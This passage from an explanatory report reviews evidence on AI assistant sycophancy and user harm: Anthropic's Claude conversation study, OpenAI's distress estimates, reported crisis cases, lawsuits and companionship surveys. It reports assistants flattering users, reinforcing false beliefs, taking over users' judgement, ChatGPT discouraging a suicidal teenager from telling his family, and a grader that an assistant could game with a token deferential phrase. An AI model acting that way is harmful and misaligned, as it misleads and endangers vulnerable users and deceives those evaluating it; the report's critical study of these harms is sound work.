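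These results cover only one company's models, so they don't establish a trend across the industry. Personalisation may be making sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. The researchers designed the questions to invite flattery, so the increase in ordinary use could be smaller. But assistants increasingly store information about their users, and a sycophancy test that starts each conversation without that information would miss this effect.

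## Usage records and reported harms

Developers can also look for harm in what people type to their assistants. These records cover real decisions and far more people than any trial. But a conversation usually ends before its consequences appear, and users are not randomly assigned.

### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic. They looked for ways an assistant could distort a user's beliefs (for instance, by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her), her value judgements (by calling her partner "toxic" when she asks who is in the right), or her actions (by writing a message that she sends unchanged, although it isn't what she would have wanted to say).

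The standard in the second and third cases is the user's own values, so it is closer to reflective preference than to a list of goods. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has not disempowered them in this sense.

One Claude model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

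| What the assistant could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The severe rates are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

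The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Where beliefs were at risk, Claude had most often agreed too emphatically with what the user already thought, and the user then built on the answer and asked for more agreement. Claude had rarely made anything up in these conversations.

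These rates are per conversation, so they don't measure the share of users affected. If people have 10 conversations a week, or 520 a year, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means the average user has 0.4 conversations a year with severe potential to distort beliefs. If these conversations were spread randomly across users, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If each affected user had 50 a year, only 0.8% of users would be affected, but they would be in much more trouble. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which case is closer to the truth.

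They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message have no particular reason to return and tell the assistant.

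### How users rated these conversations

The researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also held across subjects, so the pattern isn't merely the result of people rating personal advice more kindly than computer code.

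When the potential harm seemed to have occurred, ratings differed by the type of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. A company that monitors ratings might therefore learn about a message that ended a friendship but miss a delusion, because the deluded user is likely to be satisfied with the conversation.

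This split results partly from how the researchers identified the cases. To find people who had acted against their values, they looked for expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. One sign they used for an adopted false belief was praise, such as "you've opened my eyes". The first group would leave out people who never realised that a message they sent betrayed their values, and those people might well have rated the conversation highly.

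The main comparison has other weaknesses. The few people who rate conversations tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and no user saw an alternative answer. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a conversation in which Claude called her sister manipulative may have liked Claude's patience, and might have rated a more balanced conversation just as highly. The trials of flattering advice are better evidence on this point because participants received randomly assigned answers.

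Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The rise is surprising because Anthropic says sycophancy was declining from one model to the next. Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people may be clicking thumbs-down over broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated ones. However, the rate also rose within the highest-risk subjects, which a change in the mix of subjects can't explain. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

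### What a preference model rewarded

If users approve of these conversations, a preference model might reward them too. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that could lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement. They kept the 360 in which a model told to take over the user's judgement did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best one.

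Giving the preference model more answers to pick from barely changed how often it picked one that took over the user's judgement. An artificial scorer that always avoided the problem could find better answers, so they were usually available, but the preference model favoured neither kind of answer much. Training with this model would therefore not push an assistant strongly towards such answers, which is more reassuring than the thumbs-up data, but it would not correct the habit either. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the result doesn't show what happens in ordinary use.

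The grader sometimes passed one answer and failed another that gave identical advice, because only the first included a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

### When deferring is reasonable

A conversation can have severe potential for distortion without doing any harm. The researchers compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls what medicine patients can get and much of what they understand about their illness. This arrangement gives the doctor great power over patients, but it usually serves them well.

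A woman whose husband has just died might ask an assistant which letters to send, then send its drafts unchanged. If the letters are sound and she would rather not think about them, her thumbs-up is accurate. The researchers accept that high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also think that in an acute crisis, getting someone to safety should come before encouraging them to decide for themselves.

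Transcripts alone are not enough to distinguish reasonable deference from harmful deference. That depends on whether the advice was good and what the person would say about it later, so the researchers recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead of conversations. The right-hand column shows its percentages as numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

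| What a user's messages suggested in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also says it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When conditions are this rare, a system's false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases it catches. Suppose 4 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 3 of them but wrongly flags 4 others. It would then flag 7 in 10,000, which is OpenAI's figure, but 4 of those 7 would show no such signs.

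Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because some people develop psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot. If 5 in 10,000 people would show signs in a given week without ChatGPT, then 400,000 of the 560,000 would have shown signs anyway, and ChatGPT might account for the other 160,000. If the rate without ChatGPT were 9 in 10,000, ChatGPT might have helped. To tell which is true, a researcher would need a similar group of people who didn't use ChatGPT, assessed in the same way. A survey or medical interview could do that, but OpenAI's software can't, because it has no messages from people who don't use ChatGPT.

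The danger may also be larger than the table implies. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. Most of them would not show signs of psychosis in a given week.

OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesirable answers in conversations with people in distress by 65–80%, judged against guidelines it had checked with clinicians. This measures ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI gives no figures on whether fewer of these people came to harm.

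### Reported cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one case, ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. In another, Adam Raine, a teenager in California who had signed up for ChatGPT to get help with schoolwork, began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He took his life in April.

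Cases like these establish some things that statistics can't. The transcripts show what the chatbot said, and we don't need a control group to judge that it should not have discouraged a suicidal boy from confiding in his family. When someone acts on a peculiar idea that first appeared in the chatbot's answers, there is good reason to think the idea came from the chatbot. It is much harder to know whether the person would have had a crisis anyway, perhaps over some other idea.

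The count of 50 can't be turned into a rate because it includes only the cases that reporters found. Reporters hear about people whose families contact them or go to court, so they presumably miss many cases. They are also unlikely to hear from someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend. Dividing 50 by 800 million would give a reassuringly small number, but it wouldn't measure how common these cases are.

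The cases show how little OpenAI had learned from its own monitoring. In early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. One of the first warnings came from odd emails to Sam Altman and other executives, written by people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These users returned daily, which would have raised ChatGPT's scores on the measures OpenAI was tracking. Including more users in its tests would not have helped OpenAI detect harms it wasn't recording.

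### Lawsuits

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. A year later, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco alone. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, filed three of the newer cases in October over the death of a 15-year-old and other people's mental health.

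Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Their argument is close to the claim that users' approval diverges from their interest. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better treated as one argument than as eight independent findings.

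The allegations remain unproven. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The states' approach has a precedent in social media. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta. Similar consumer-protection claims have since won $942 million from the company, which reached a major settlement in August 2026. A settlement can lead to changes in a product, but the parties can settle without establishing whether the product harmed anyone, or how many people it harmed. Companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

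A verdict against OpenAI in a wrongful-death case would be better evidence about one person than about users in general. The jury decides whether the company is legally responsible for that person's death, and has no reason to estimate how often such deaths occur or how many people the same product helped. Litigation may be more useful for making companies' own research public, as it did with Meta's deactivation study.

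### People who use chatbots for company

Surveys at least let researchers compare different kinds of users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

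People who used the site mainly for companionship had lower well-being than people who used it as intensively for other reasons. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, so time spent on the site was a poor indicator of who was struggling.

Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. Their figures allow a more precise description. Among people who came for other reasons, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. For companionship users, the difference was

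0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points

or practically nothing. Intensive companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones. The gap widened because intensive users of other kinds were doing better. Confiding in the chatbot showed a more worrying pattern. Among companionship users, each extra standard deviation of willingness to confide went with well-being about 0.30 points lower. Both patterns appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason, but not when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots.

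The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether loneliness or companionship use came first. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and 60 of them seek companionship from a chatbot, as do 60 of the other 800. Half of the companionship users are then lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. Now suppose the chatbot relieves the loneliness of 20 of those 60 lonely users. A third of the companionship users are still lonely, about twice the share among everyone else, so a survey would make the chatbot look harmful even though it helped.

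Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and found some support for it, since people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. A single survey can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The announcement also singles out people with few social ties, but the study found that companionship use was linked to low well-being about as strongly in people with many ties as in people with few.

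Following people over time helps show whether short-term satisfaction and long-term interest diverge. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four countries up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any given point.

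People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both links are real, isolation and chatbot use could each increase the other. But the second link appeared only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

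The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. Someone whose friendship is slowly fading might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July. The chatbot would then appear to have caused loneliness that was already developing. Folk and Dunn asked about sudden changes such as breakups and moving house, but gradual drift is harder to record. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The same doubt applies to the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier users ended up lonelier.

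### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Estimates of how many people depend on chatbots vary widely with the definition. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of its weekly users, and the Claude study found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists a survey of 1,000 users that classed 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. These studies covered different products and people, but the 76% figure probably includes a good deal of ordinary liking and habit.

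Psychologists use stricter definitions of attachment and problematic use. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In classic attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when separated. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite harm. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not show that people's bonds with chatbots and robots met the standard for true attachment or for a distinct behavioural addiction.

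The conclusion covers only what researchers have measured so far. The review included just twelve studies, two of which had not been peer reviewed. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search, so they do not claim to have found everything. Some of the research also lacked any comparison. In one survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot. Those figures would fit equally well whether the app comforts lonely people or keeps them lonely.

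Without waiting for stronger proof, psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) propose in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* viewing intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. They rely on emerging clinical observations, which can help identify a new problem but have the same weakness as the newspaper cases, because clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell.

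A diagnosis of addiction could help someone get treatment, but a product can also harm people who would never qualify for that diagnosis. The café owner, for example, talked to her assistant for practical reasons and could have stopped at any time. But an isolated man might meet every criterion for attachment to a chatbot and still be better off with it than he was alone.
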